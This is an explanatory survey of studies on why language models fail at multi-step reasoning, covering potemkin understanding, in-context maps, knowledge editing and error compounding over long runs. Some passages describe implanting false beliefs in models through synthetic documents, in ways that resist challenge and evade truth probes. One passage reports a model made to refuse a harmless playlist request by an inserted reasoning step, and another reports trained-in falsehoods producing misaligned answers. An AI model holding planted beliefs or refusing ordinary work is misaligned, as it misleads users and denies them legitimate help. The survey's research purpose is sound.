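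A fixed number of layers will eventually be too few as sequences get longer. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into traces of running programs that sometimes print the current state. Transformers still failed, while some linear recurrent networks, which update a memory after each token, succeeded. Written reasoning isn't always enough either. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), only three of ten language models solved all five problems with 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

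## Concepts a model can define or encode but fails to apply

A model can represent a bridge entity correctly and still be unable to look up a second fact about it. It can also represent a general concept, such as a rhyme scheme or the rules of a puzzle, but fail to apply it to new cases, as a chain of reasoning requires.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers can test a concept with only a few questions because people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a correct definition is equally good evidence that a language model understands a concept. They use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model correctly answers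 the questions that would show understanding in a person but misapplies the concept elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, write a new one under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they became or stopped being instances of the concept.

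In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write in this scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that they didn't.

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
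| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for classification is twice the error rate because a model that guesses on yes/no questions is wrong half the time, so 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than guessing. If a chain of reasoning requires three classifications and the errors are independent, a model with this error rate (27.5%) gets all three right only about 38% of the time (0.725³).

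### What else could cause the failures

The generation tasks tested whether models could satisfy other constraints as well as apply the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique that was about friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In game theory, some prompts required all the payoffs to be different numbers. Taken literally, this is impossible for a symmetric game, where both players get the same payoff if they choose the same strategy. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but got only 18% of the classification questions wrong, so the constraints may explain much of its failure. But each model had at most nine of these generation tasks.

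Psychological biases showed the opposite pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generation or editing but got 31% of the classifications wrong. The classification questions asked whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. Some posts must be ambiguous, so a fourth psychologist would presumably disagree with the majority on a few too.

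A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. This is a serious problem for the claim that no person would show the same combination of right and wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept wouldn't make, but they chose the examples for that purpose. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, but only the classification rate was doubled, so the 40% for generation and editing needs no correction.

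The researchers considered whether a definition alone is too weak a test. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. This only modestly raised its chance of passing a further test of ten classification questions. But that test is strict. If passing requires ten correct answers, a model that gets each question right 90% of the time passes only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

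### Contradicting its own examples

A model could have a slightly wrong but consistent version of a concept, or it could apply the concept differently from one question to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each one was an instance of the concept.

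The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average (0.22 on the doubled scale). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 2% or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with about half of its own examples from game theory, no better than chance.

Consistency did not guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 38% and 36% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce long written reasoning. R1 may have had a consistent but wrong version of some concepts, or it may have struggled with other demands of the tasks.

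The researchers also built an automatic test from MMLU exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its answers. In one example, Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but graded this answer as incorrect.

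The models also had to grade their answers after inserting a subtle mistake into them. Across both kinds of answer, the grade was wrong 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because the test doesn't detect when a model approves its own wrong answers. But some grades may be wrong for other reasons. The model may have failed to insert a real mistake, or it may have rejected a right answer because the prompt told it to accept only completely correct reasoning.

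In all these tests, a correct definition or first answer is the only evidence that the model has the concept. The researchers didn't examine hidden states, so a model may have reproduced a familiar definition without representing the concept in a form that helps it judge examples. It may also represent the concept differently for different tasks. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

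### Learning a map from the prompt

Hidden states can show more directly whether a model has encoded something that it then fails to use. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied this with maps that the models had to infer from the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to positions on a line of 16 or 25, or on a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid. The prompt listed the words along a random walk through the grid, or randomly chosen pairs of neighbours from the line.

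As the prompt got longer, the hidden states of neighbouring words became more alike. The researchers measured this with the ratio

squared distances between neighbouring words / squared distances between all pairs of words

where each part is a sum over pairs and a lower value means that neighbours are closer together. They also checked whether words further apart on the map were further apart in the hidden states. By these measures, three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B all learned the layouts, though in some cases the pattern faded again in longer prompts.

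The researchers then tested whether the models could use the layout. After the walk or the pairs, the prompt gave several examples of a rule, usually ten, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Suppose a line begins with the words *river*, *clock*, *apple* and *chair*:

| Rule | Example | Do the two words appear side by side earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| One step along | river → clock | Yes |
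| Two steps along | river → apple | No |

A model can often give the right answer for the one-step rule by naming any neighbour. In a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first of these has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so picking a neighbour at random is right (1 + 14 × ½)/15 ≈ 53% of the time. On a 4 × 4 grid, it is right 33% of the time.

The four open models did poorly on nearly all the tasks. Their best grid results were about 40%, on the one-step and two-step rules for the 4 × 4 grid. For the one-step rule, that is only slightly better than naming a random neighbour. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75% right on the same grid, so those models could learn the rule when they had the layout in a usable form.

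Even without a rule, a smaller change hurt performance. The model could reliably continue a walk with a legal next word when the walk was part of its own reply. It did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and it had to begin a new reply, although the layout was about equally clear in the hidden states in both cases.

### Is the map encoded at all?

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't, even if a probe can read it. They conclude that the maps are mostly inert, but they didn't test this with activation patching, so the evidence comes from the similarity of the hidden states and the wrong answers.

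This similarity could arise even if the model had never combined the separate moves into one map. Through attention, the hidden state for *clock* may contain information about the words just before it, which in a walk are its neighbours.

A model needs more than accurate distances to apply the two-step rule. At most two words are two steps from any word on a line, but up to eight can be on a grid, and the model has to work out from the examples which direction the rule follows. This may be why grids are so much harder. It also fits the results of Detkov and colleagues, whose models could name direct neighbours in a network but often failed to name points two connections away.

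When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their hidden states reflected the layout less well than they had during the walk. This suggests that the map may be missing where the model has to use it. If so, the failure is partly a base error, because the representation changes before the model applies the rule.

### Reasoning models on the same maps

Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of them did much better than the open models on lines, with both the one-step and two-step rules. On grids, accuracy dropped sharply for all four. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the layout, so their errors did not come from failing to learn the rule.

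The researchers couldn't examine the hidden states of these models, so they asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models usually described a grid of the right size, though an answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Hints about the grid's size improved performance on the rules but did not make it perfect.

It isn't clear how much the written reasoning helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse with its reasoning limited to 128 tokens, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning at all. A model could in principle solve the problem by writing down the whole grid and reading the answer off it, but reconstructing a grid from a walk of 1,500 tokens gives it many chances to make a mistake. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

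### Stacking blocks under misleading names

A longer chain of reasoning may give a model time to adapt its representations to a new situation. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The model had to rearrange four blocks into a given set of stacks, moving one block at a time. It solved 96% of the puzzles when the actions had their usual names.

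The researchers then replaced the names with unrelated words and kept the rules the same. They used 15 sets of names, each with the same 300 puzzles. Here are three of the sets:

| Action | Set 1 | Set 10 | Set 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | attack | plant | whisper |
| Put down a block | succumb | harvest | banish |
| Stack a block on another | overcome | nurture | entangle |
| Take a block off another | feast | prune | unmask |
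| Puzzles solved | 33% | 5% | 48% |

The gardening words in set 10 were the hardest. They already have related meanings, which probably makes it harder for the model to treat them as labels for moving blocks. Names made of random letters worked best (65%), but there the model recognised the original puzzle and translated the names back, so the researchers left this set out of their other experiments.

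To track how the model represented an action during its reasoning, the researchers averaged the hidden states wherever the action's name appeared within a short stretch of text, then subtracted the average over all four actions. The representations of "attack" in set 1 and "plant" in set 10, which named the same action, had little in common at first. They became more alike as the reasoning went on, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Representations of different actions moved apart. The model had begun to encode what each action did in the puzzle, regardless of its name.

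The same change occurred when QwQ's base model, which had no special training in reasoning, read QwQ's text, so the ability to adapt doesn't seem to come from that training. The training leads the model to write the long text in which it can adapt.

### How much do refined representations help?

The researchers used steering to test whether the model uses these refined representations. They collected them at about 7,000 tokens from puzzles that QwQ had solved, then mixed them into its reasoning on 100 new puzzles between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever an action or a block relation was named, they set

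new hidden state = ⅔ × current hidden state + ⅓ × refined representation

and rescaled the result to its original length.

The gains were small. The statistically significant ones averaged between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points over 14 sets of names, from a starting accuracy of about 25%. Representations averaged across the sets helped slightly more than those from the same set. The largest gain was 11 points, for set 1, but that figure comes from the best of four layers.

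Even the small average gains are uncertain. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested two kinds of refined representation in four layers, and three of the eight results had a p-value below 0.05, the lowest being 0.021. A standard correction for eight tests would require a value below about 0.006, so none would pass.

The control results are also mixed. In layer 20, random vectors didn't help, which suggests that the content of the refined representations matters there. In the first ten layers, random vectors raised accuracy, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading meanings of the words. In a smaller set of runs, mismatched representations, such as the one for stacking inserted at the word for picking up, helped about as much as the right ones from layer 30 on. An improvement in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the meaning of a particular action.

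Two other experiments offer some evidence that the meaning matters. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. When the researchers replaced the model's own representations with shared ones, accuracy was also higher if the shared ones matched the actions than if they didn't. But the model kept reasonable accuracy when a single vector replaced all the actions, so it must be able to tell which action is meant from elsewhere in the text.

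The study is good evidence that QwQ encodes the actions more abstractly as it reasons, but much weaker evidence that this is why it solves the puzzles, because the interventions account for only a small part of its success.

### Following a concept through written reasoning

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Concept Walk to follow the concept of safety through the chain of thought of Qwen 3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The prompts are requests to a music assistant, some harmless and some hateful or harmful, such as one for a playlist celebrating fascism.

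They calculated a safety direction as a difference of averages between unsafe and safe requests. They then split the model's reasoning into steps, averaged the hidden states within each step and calculated

score of step s = cosine similarity (average hidden state in step s, safety direction)

A higher score means the hidden states look more like those for an unsafe request. Unsafe requests had much higher scores at the start of the reasoning, as expected.

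The researchers then inserted a flawed step near the middle of the reasoning. For example, after a request for classic rock tunes, they inserted a statement that this was a "violative request" that the model shouldn't answer. The model continued from there and refused. When the user wanted a playlist for a bar crawl, the model considered a similar statement, decided that the request was ordinary and made the playlist. The researchers call a case hard if the flawed step changed the final response and easy if it didn't.

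After the flawed step, the safety score stayed different for many steps in hard cases, but in easy cases it changed only briefly before returning to its earlier course. Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses its written reasoning in hard cases but largely does not in easy ones.

The first conclusion is reasonable, since changing the text changed the response. But the lasting change in the safety score adds little support for it. The researchers chose the safety direction partly because removing it made the model refuse fewer unsafe requests, so the direction may track only whether the model is about to refuse. They sorted the cases by whether the response changed, and a model about to refuse a harmless request would be expected to keep a high score.

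The second conclusion doesn't follow from the results. In the bar crawl example, the model examined the false statement and rejected it, which is how a chain of reasoning should correct an error. So a return to the original score is compatible with reasoning that works well. The paper also gives no overall effect sizes, and some groups of cases are small.

The score measures what the hidden states encode at each step, but it doesn't show whether the final response depends on it. The researchers tested the influence of the safety direction only when the model answered without written reasoning. A more direct test would be to remove the hidden states' change along this direction after the flawed step, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model still refuses to recommend classic rock.

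## What a model infers from a planted false fact

When a model reaches a wrong conclusion, researchers usually have to work out afterwards whether one of its base concepts was wrong. If they plant the error themselves, for example by teaching the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they know exactly which fact is false and can check which of the model's other answers change.

### If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome

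Some answers about the tower should change and others should stay the same:

| Question | True answer | Answer if the tower is in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Italy |
| Which river is nearest? | The Seine | The Tiber |
| Is it north or south of Lyon? | North | South |
| Which time zone is it in? | Central European Time | Central European Time |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
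| When did it open? | 1889 | 1889 |

Facts about other things should stay the same too. The Louvre is still in Paris, and Paris is still the capital of France.

Paris and Rome share a time zone, so a correct answer about the Eiffel Tower's time zone doesn't show which city the model used. Other answers depend on how the tower came to be in Rome, which the planted fact doesn't specify. If workers moved it there last year, it still stood at the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, but not if it was always in Rome.

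Cohen, Biran and colleagues called such further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They found that the main methods for editing a model's knowledge often failed to make these changes consistently. Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on multi-step questions in *MQuAKE* (2023). After real-world updates, such as a new head of state, nearly all the methods made GPT-J repeat the new fact almost perfectly. But its accuracy on multi-step questions fell well below that of the unedited model, and planting more facts at once lowered it further.

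### How a weight edit works

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods that change a model's parameters directly. They treat a matrix W in one or more layers as a lookup table. The model's internal state at the end of "Eiffel Tower" supplies a key k, and the matrix returns a value Wk that helps later layers produce "Paris". The editor finds a new value v that leads to "Rome" and changes the matrix so that the same key returns v. In its simplest form, the change is

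new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

For another key q, the output then changes by

(v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

If q is at right angles to k, its output doesn't change. If q has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it, its output changes by 30% as much as the output for the Eiffel Tower. The actual methods add safeguards. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts the change to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

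The formula suggests why related facts can stay unchanged. The question "Which famous iron tower stands in Paris?" starts from the key for Paris, which the edit was designed to leave alone. The edit's position also matters, because if a question describes the tower instead of naming it, the model may identify the tower only in layers above the edit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found that some components in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Large matter for multi-step questions but stay inactive when the model recalls a single fact. An edit fitted to a single question may not reach those components.

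The old fact may also survive the edit. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), ROME and MEMIT redirect the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves the old answer, rather than rewriting its stored knowledge. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares editing to an adversarial attack, since both search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Searching for the smallest change favours shortcuts over updating everything the fact implies.

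### Documents from an invented world

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues asked whether a planted fact can work like one the model learned in its original training. They compared three methods on 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, planting one fact at a time:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
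- For weight editing, they split each fact's story into single-sentence claims and planted these with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world where the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One planted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model applied this fact in related tasks by asking for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Higher temperatures wear out ovens faster, so the planted fact should raise the estimate. The researchers used a judge model to classify each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and left out unclear answers.

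Prompted and document-trained models usually applied the planted facts to such questions, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, so it is poorly suited to a detailed story. But giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced 40,000 varied documents with as many paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on distant consequences. A model can therefore repeat a planted fact reliably without having learned to use it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between practised and isolated facts in the small model they trained.

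It is less clear how much the document-trained models inferred for themselves. The description the documents were based on included some implications of the false fact, so the training texts may have stated consequences that the tests then asked about. For example, a model that has read about Italian engineers repainting the Eiffel Tower doesn't have to infer that the tower is in Italy. Leaving one consequence out of all the documents and testing only that one would separate inference from recall.

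### Plausible and implausible facts

Prompted models often abandoned the planted fact when the researchers told them to answer from first principles or had another model argue against it. Document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to convert their opponent. How well this worked depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of planted fact | Example | Withstood challenge | Adversarial probes failed to detect it |
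|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | All facts |
| Earlier event with a false outcome | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually | None reported |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Not reliably | None reported |

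Obvious falsehoods, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, are the hardest to plant. The first row is the least informative about the effect of training, because the original model often already favoured the false version. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained much of the variation in how well training planted a fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests.

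The last column comes from a strict test on Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the model and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Including planted true facts kept the probes from just learning to recognise planted material. But the model doesn't necessarily represent a fact as false just because the probes classify it as false. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

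By contrast, an ordinary truth probe, trained only on general knowledge, usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false in both prompted and document-trained models. Prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, so passing this probe doesn't show a lasting belief. The probe may measure what the model currently treats as true, as Lampinen and colleagues' truth direction may have done in the conversation about chakras.

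In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to use a prompt to get the same effect as training on documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its fact in a tag at the start. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model used them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the model did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

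One planted fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The test questions were indirect, such as how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. The model did nearly as well on them as models trained on documents about the particular fact, except for events after its original training data ended. It was less likely to hold on to a fact when a user pushed back.

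Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but not when the trained model did. Models trained on documents about one false fact still flagged other false facts, so the training hadn't made them accept false facts in general. However, the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it could miss a sign of falsehood that training had moved elsewhere.

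### Spread or contradiction

Planting a false fact in a model, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, can affect its later reasoning in two ways. The model may apply the false fact consistently and infer that the tower is in Italy, by the Tiber and south of Lyon. Or it may be inconsistent, placing the tower in Rome or Paris depending on the question.

Suppose a travel plan needs three conclusions about where the tower is, and each independently has an 80% chance of fitting the planted location, Rome, and a 20% chance of fitting Paris. All three then fit Rome in 51% of plans (0.8³) and Paris in 0.8% (0.2³). The other 48% mix the two and would be wrong whether the tower was in Rome or Paris. A model that follows the planted fact in most of its answers may therefore still produce many inconsistent plans.

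A planted false fact is easier to detect when some of the model's other answers contradict it. A consistency test with questions about the tower's country and nearest river will catch a model that answers "Italy" and "the Seine", but not one whose answers all fit the false fact.

Even document training can leave a model inconsistent. The model that learned an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked for a critique of a text that stated it.

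Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured contradictions within a single answer. An edited Llama 3.1 8B would first give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, then correct it to Paris. Such contradictions occurred in 4.1% to 29.3% of answers to direct questions from their dataset, depending on the editing method. They were much more common when the question offered both answers and asked for details about the subject. Counting contradictions on either kind of question, the rate was nearly 30% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method.

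The researchers then forced unedited models to begin their answer with the false fact. Qwen2.5-7B retracted it up to 95.6% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from overwriting isolated facts rather than from damage done by the editing methods. But an unedited model can be expected to correct a false sentence it was forced to produce. The edited models contradicted themselves much less often, which suggests that editing does more than force the first words of an answer.

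When the prompt also explained how the fact had changed, the rate for the forced answers fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. In the Eiffel Tower example, the prompt said that workers had dismantled the tower and moved it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. This story reconciles the tower's history in Paris with its new location, so the model no longer has to choose between them. The prompt also repeats the false fact, which may account for part of the improvement. Li and colleagues then trained models to reason this way without the story in the prompt. These models refuted themselves in 4.4% to 11.9% of cases and answered up to 75.3% of two-step questions correctly.

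### Does written reasoning correct the error?

Written reasoning can help a planted fact spread in edited models. In the MQuAKE experiments, GPT-J answered many more multi-step questions correctly when it wrote out the intermediate steps. Writing "Rome" helps for the same reason that writing "Texas" did in the Dallas question. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports a similar benefit, on questions with up to four steps, for models that store facts in a separate memory. These models can retrieve the updated entry for the next fact at each written step.

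Written reasoning can also bring back the old fact. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that edited reasoning models could give the new answer directly but often returned to the outdated one while reasoning. Sometimes they invented an explanation to make the new answer fit. In *CRANE* (2026), models that reason about images rejected an edit in their written reasoning when the edit contradicted the picture.

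Document-trained models corrected themselves far less often. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and tested four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, while instructing it to look for contradictions. None of the methods consistently weakened the planted facts. The model switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and some of these switches were from true to false. One answer included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still recommended 450°F.

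These results are consistent if a model's reasoning draws on facts related to the planted one. After a weight edit, most of those facts still fit Paris, so reasoning about them can expose the error. Training on varied documents leaves many of them fitting Rome instead, so further reasoning supports the error. However, the two sets of experiments used different models and facts, and nobody has shown that the related facts cause the difference.

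It is uncertain how well the strongest current models would resist a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues planted facts in the GPT-4.1 models with invented conversations instead of documents. This worked best on the largest model, but those models are now old. The researchers also point out that developers could train future models to check their beliefs as they reason.

A false fact in the prompt can disrupt a model's plan for solving a problem as well as its answer. Changing the tower's city should leave the steps "find the city, then find its country" intact. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared models' plans before and after such changes, with a score of 1 meaning that the plan stayed the same. None of the methods scored above 0.65. Some models stopped partway, and others followed different steps.

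### Damage to other knowledge

The same editing formula explains how an edit can affect facts unrelated to the Eiffel Tower. Their keys are rarely at exact right angles to the tower's, so each edit slightly changes their outputs too. If each edit moves an unrelated output in a random direction by 1% of the output's length, 1,000 edits will move it by about 32% (√1,000 × 1%).

*Moir* (2026) points out that standard tests can miss this damage because they check facts much like the edited ones. It cites earlier work in which a single editing pass changed less than 1% of a LLaMA model's parameters but brought its accuracy on other kinds of tasks close to zero. Reasoning is especially vulnerable. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing*, most methods had ruined performance on mathematics and other reasoning tests after 100 edits, although AlphaEdit did less damage.

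*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes a model that scored the same on the MMLU exam questions after 1,000 edits as before. But it had become much worse at judging when to trust a document it was given about facts that nobody had edited. Its error on this task rose about twenty times as much as it did after random changes of similar size. A model with this problem is less likely to benefit from outside information that could correct a planted error.

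Training models on documents about a single false fact also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various things were real, including actual places, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The model trained to accept facts from a tag kept most of its ability to tell them apart.

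If a model still represents the truth after being trained to state a falsehood, the contradiction may also affect its behaviour. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to state false outcomes of 12 recent events. They compared a truth probe's scores for the true and false versions to estimate how strongly each trained model still represented the truth. Models that represented it more strongly gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often (r = 0.96).

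The researchers created the training data in two ways. In the first, they told the model writing the data to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. In the second, they described a world in which the outcome had happened. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But the wording of the two datasets also differed enough for a simple word-count classifier to tell them apart. The first dataset may have taught the trained model to answer more evasively or dishonestly, so the surviving belief may not explain the difference in misalignment.

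## Long runs of simple steps

A planted false fact gives a chain of reasoning a wrong premise. But a long chain can also fail when the prompt contains every fact and the model knows the method, because the model has to get hundreds of simple steps right in a row. These failures mostly come from errors in individual steps. Each step starts from the previous result, so one mistake can leave all later steps with a wrong value.

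### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no outside knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Here is an invented run with one mistake:

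| Turn | Word | Number | True total | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | chair | −20 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | apple | 7 | 21 | 31 |

In turn 3 the model correctly adds 7 to its own wrong total. Sinha and colleagues count this as a correct step, but the run has failed, because a successful run can't contain any mistakes.

The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, working without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models went longer without a mistake, although the task doesn't require them to know more.

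If errors are independent and never corrected, the number of steps n that a model completes half the time follows from its accuracy per step, p:

pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test with short questions, but it makes the run of correct steps ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that such tests can make progress seem slower than it is.

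However, the formula doesn't describe the tested models well. If Qwen3-32B's accuracy per step were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% for half the runs to be correct after 15 turns. But the model was nearly perfect on the first step, and the measurements show that its accuracy dropped during the run.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

As a run continues, the text gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers they had written, chose how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on the step at turn 100.

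Even with a completely correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. When the researchers made more of the earlier answers wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. They inserted the mistakes themselves, so the fall can't be due to some runs being harder than others. A likely reason for the effect is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and after many wrong totals another wrong total fits the pattern.

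Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of mistakes in it rose. This is compatible with the roughly constant rate of carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in long sums, because they measured it only up to the first mistake.

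When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the share of earlier answers that were wrong, even when that share was 100%. One possible reason is that they were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning for earlier turns from the text, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up all the words again, which would also undo any earlier mistake.

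Models without reasoning did better when shown only the most recent turns. This works here because the latest total is all they need from earlier turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals was less successful. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of space for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs from three tests of AI agents. They judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of the failures in simulated household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general research questions. This evidence is weaker because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may misunderstand its situation in the same way each time, and a cleaner history wouldn't change that.

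Written reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

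### When written arithmetic produces its values

A model might work out the whole answer before it starts to write, in which case its written steps would matter little. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After seeing three solved examples, the model copies out both equations and writes "B = 5". It then repeats the equation for A, puts in the value of B to get "A = 1 + 5", and finishes with "A = 6".

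The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every layer and position in the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any position before the written steps identified B in 50.5% of problems and A in only 17.9%. During the written steps, both figures rose to nearly 100%. The probes could first identify each value a few tokens before the model wrote it. The pattern was the same in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

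Activation patching gave matching results. The researchers took hidden states from a run on a different problem and inserted them one equation at a time. Inserting them in the model's written steps often changed the final answer, while inserting them in the original problem rarely did. So the answer depends on the written steps, at least when the problem requires several steps and the model follows a set format. Kudo and colleagues point out that when a model could answer a question from general knowledge, researchers in other studies could predict its answer before it wrote anything.

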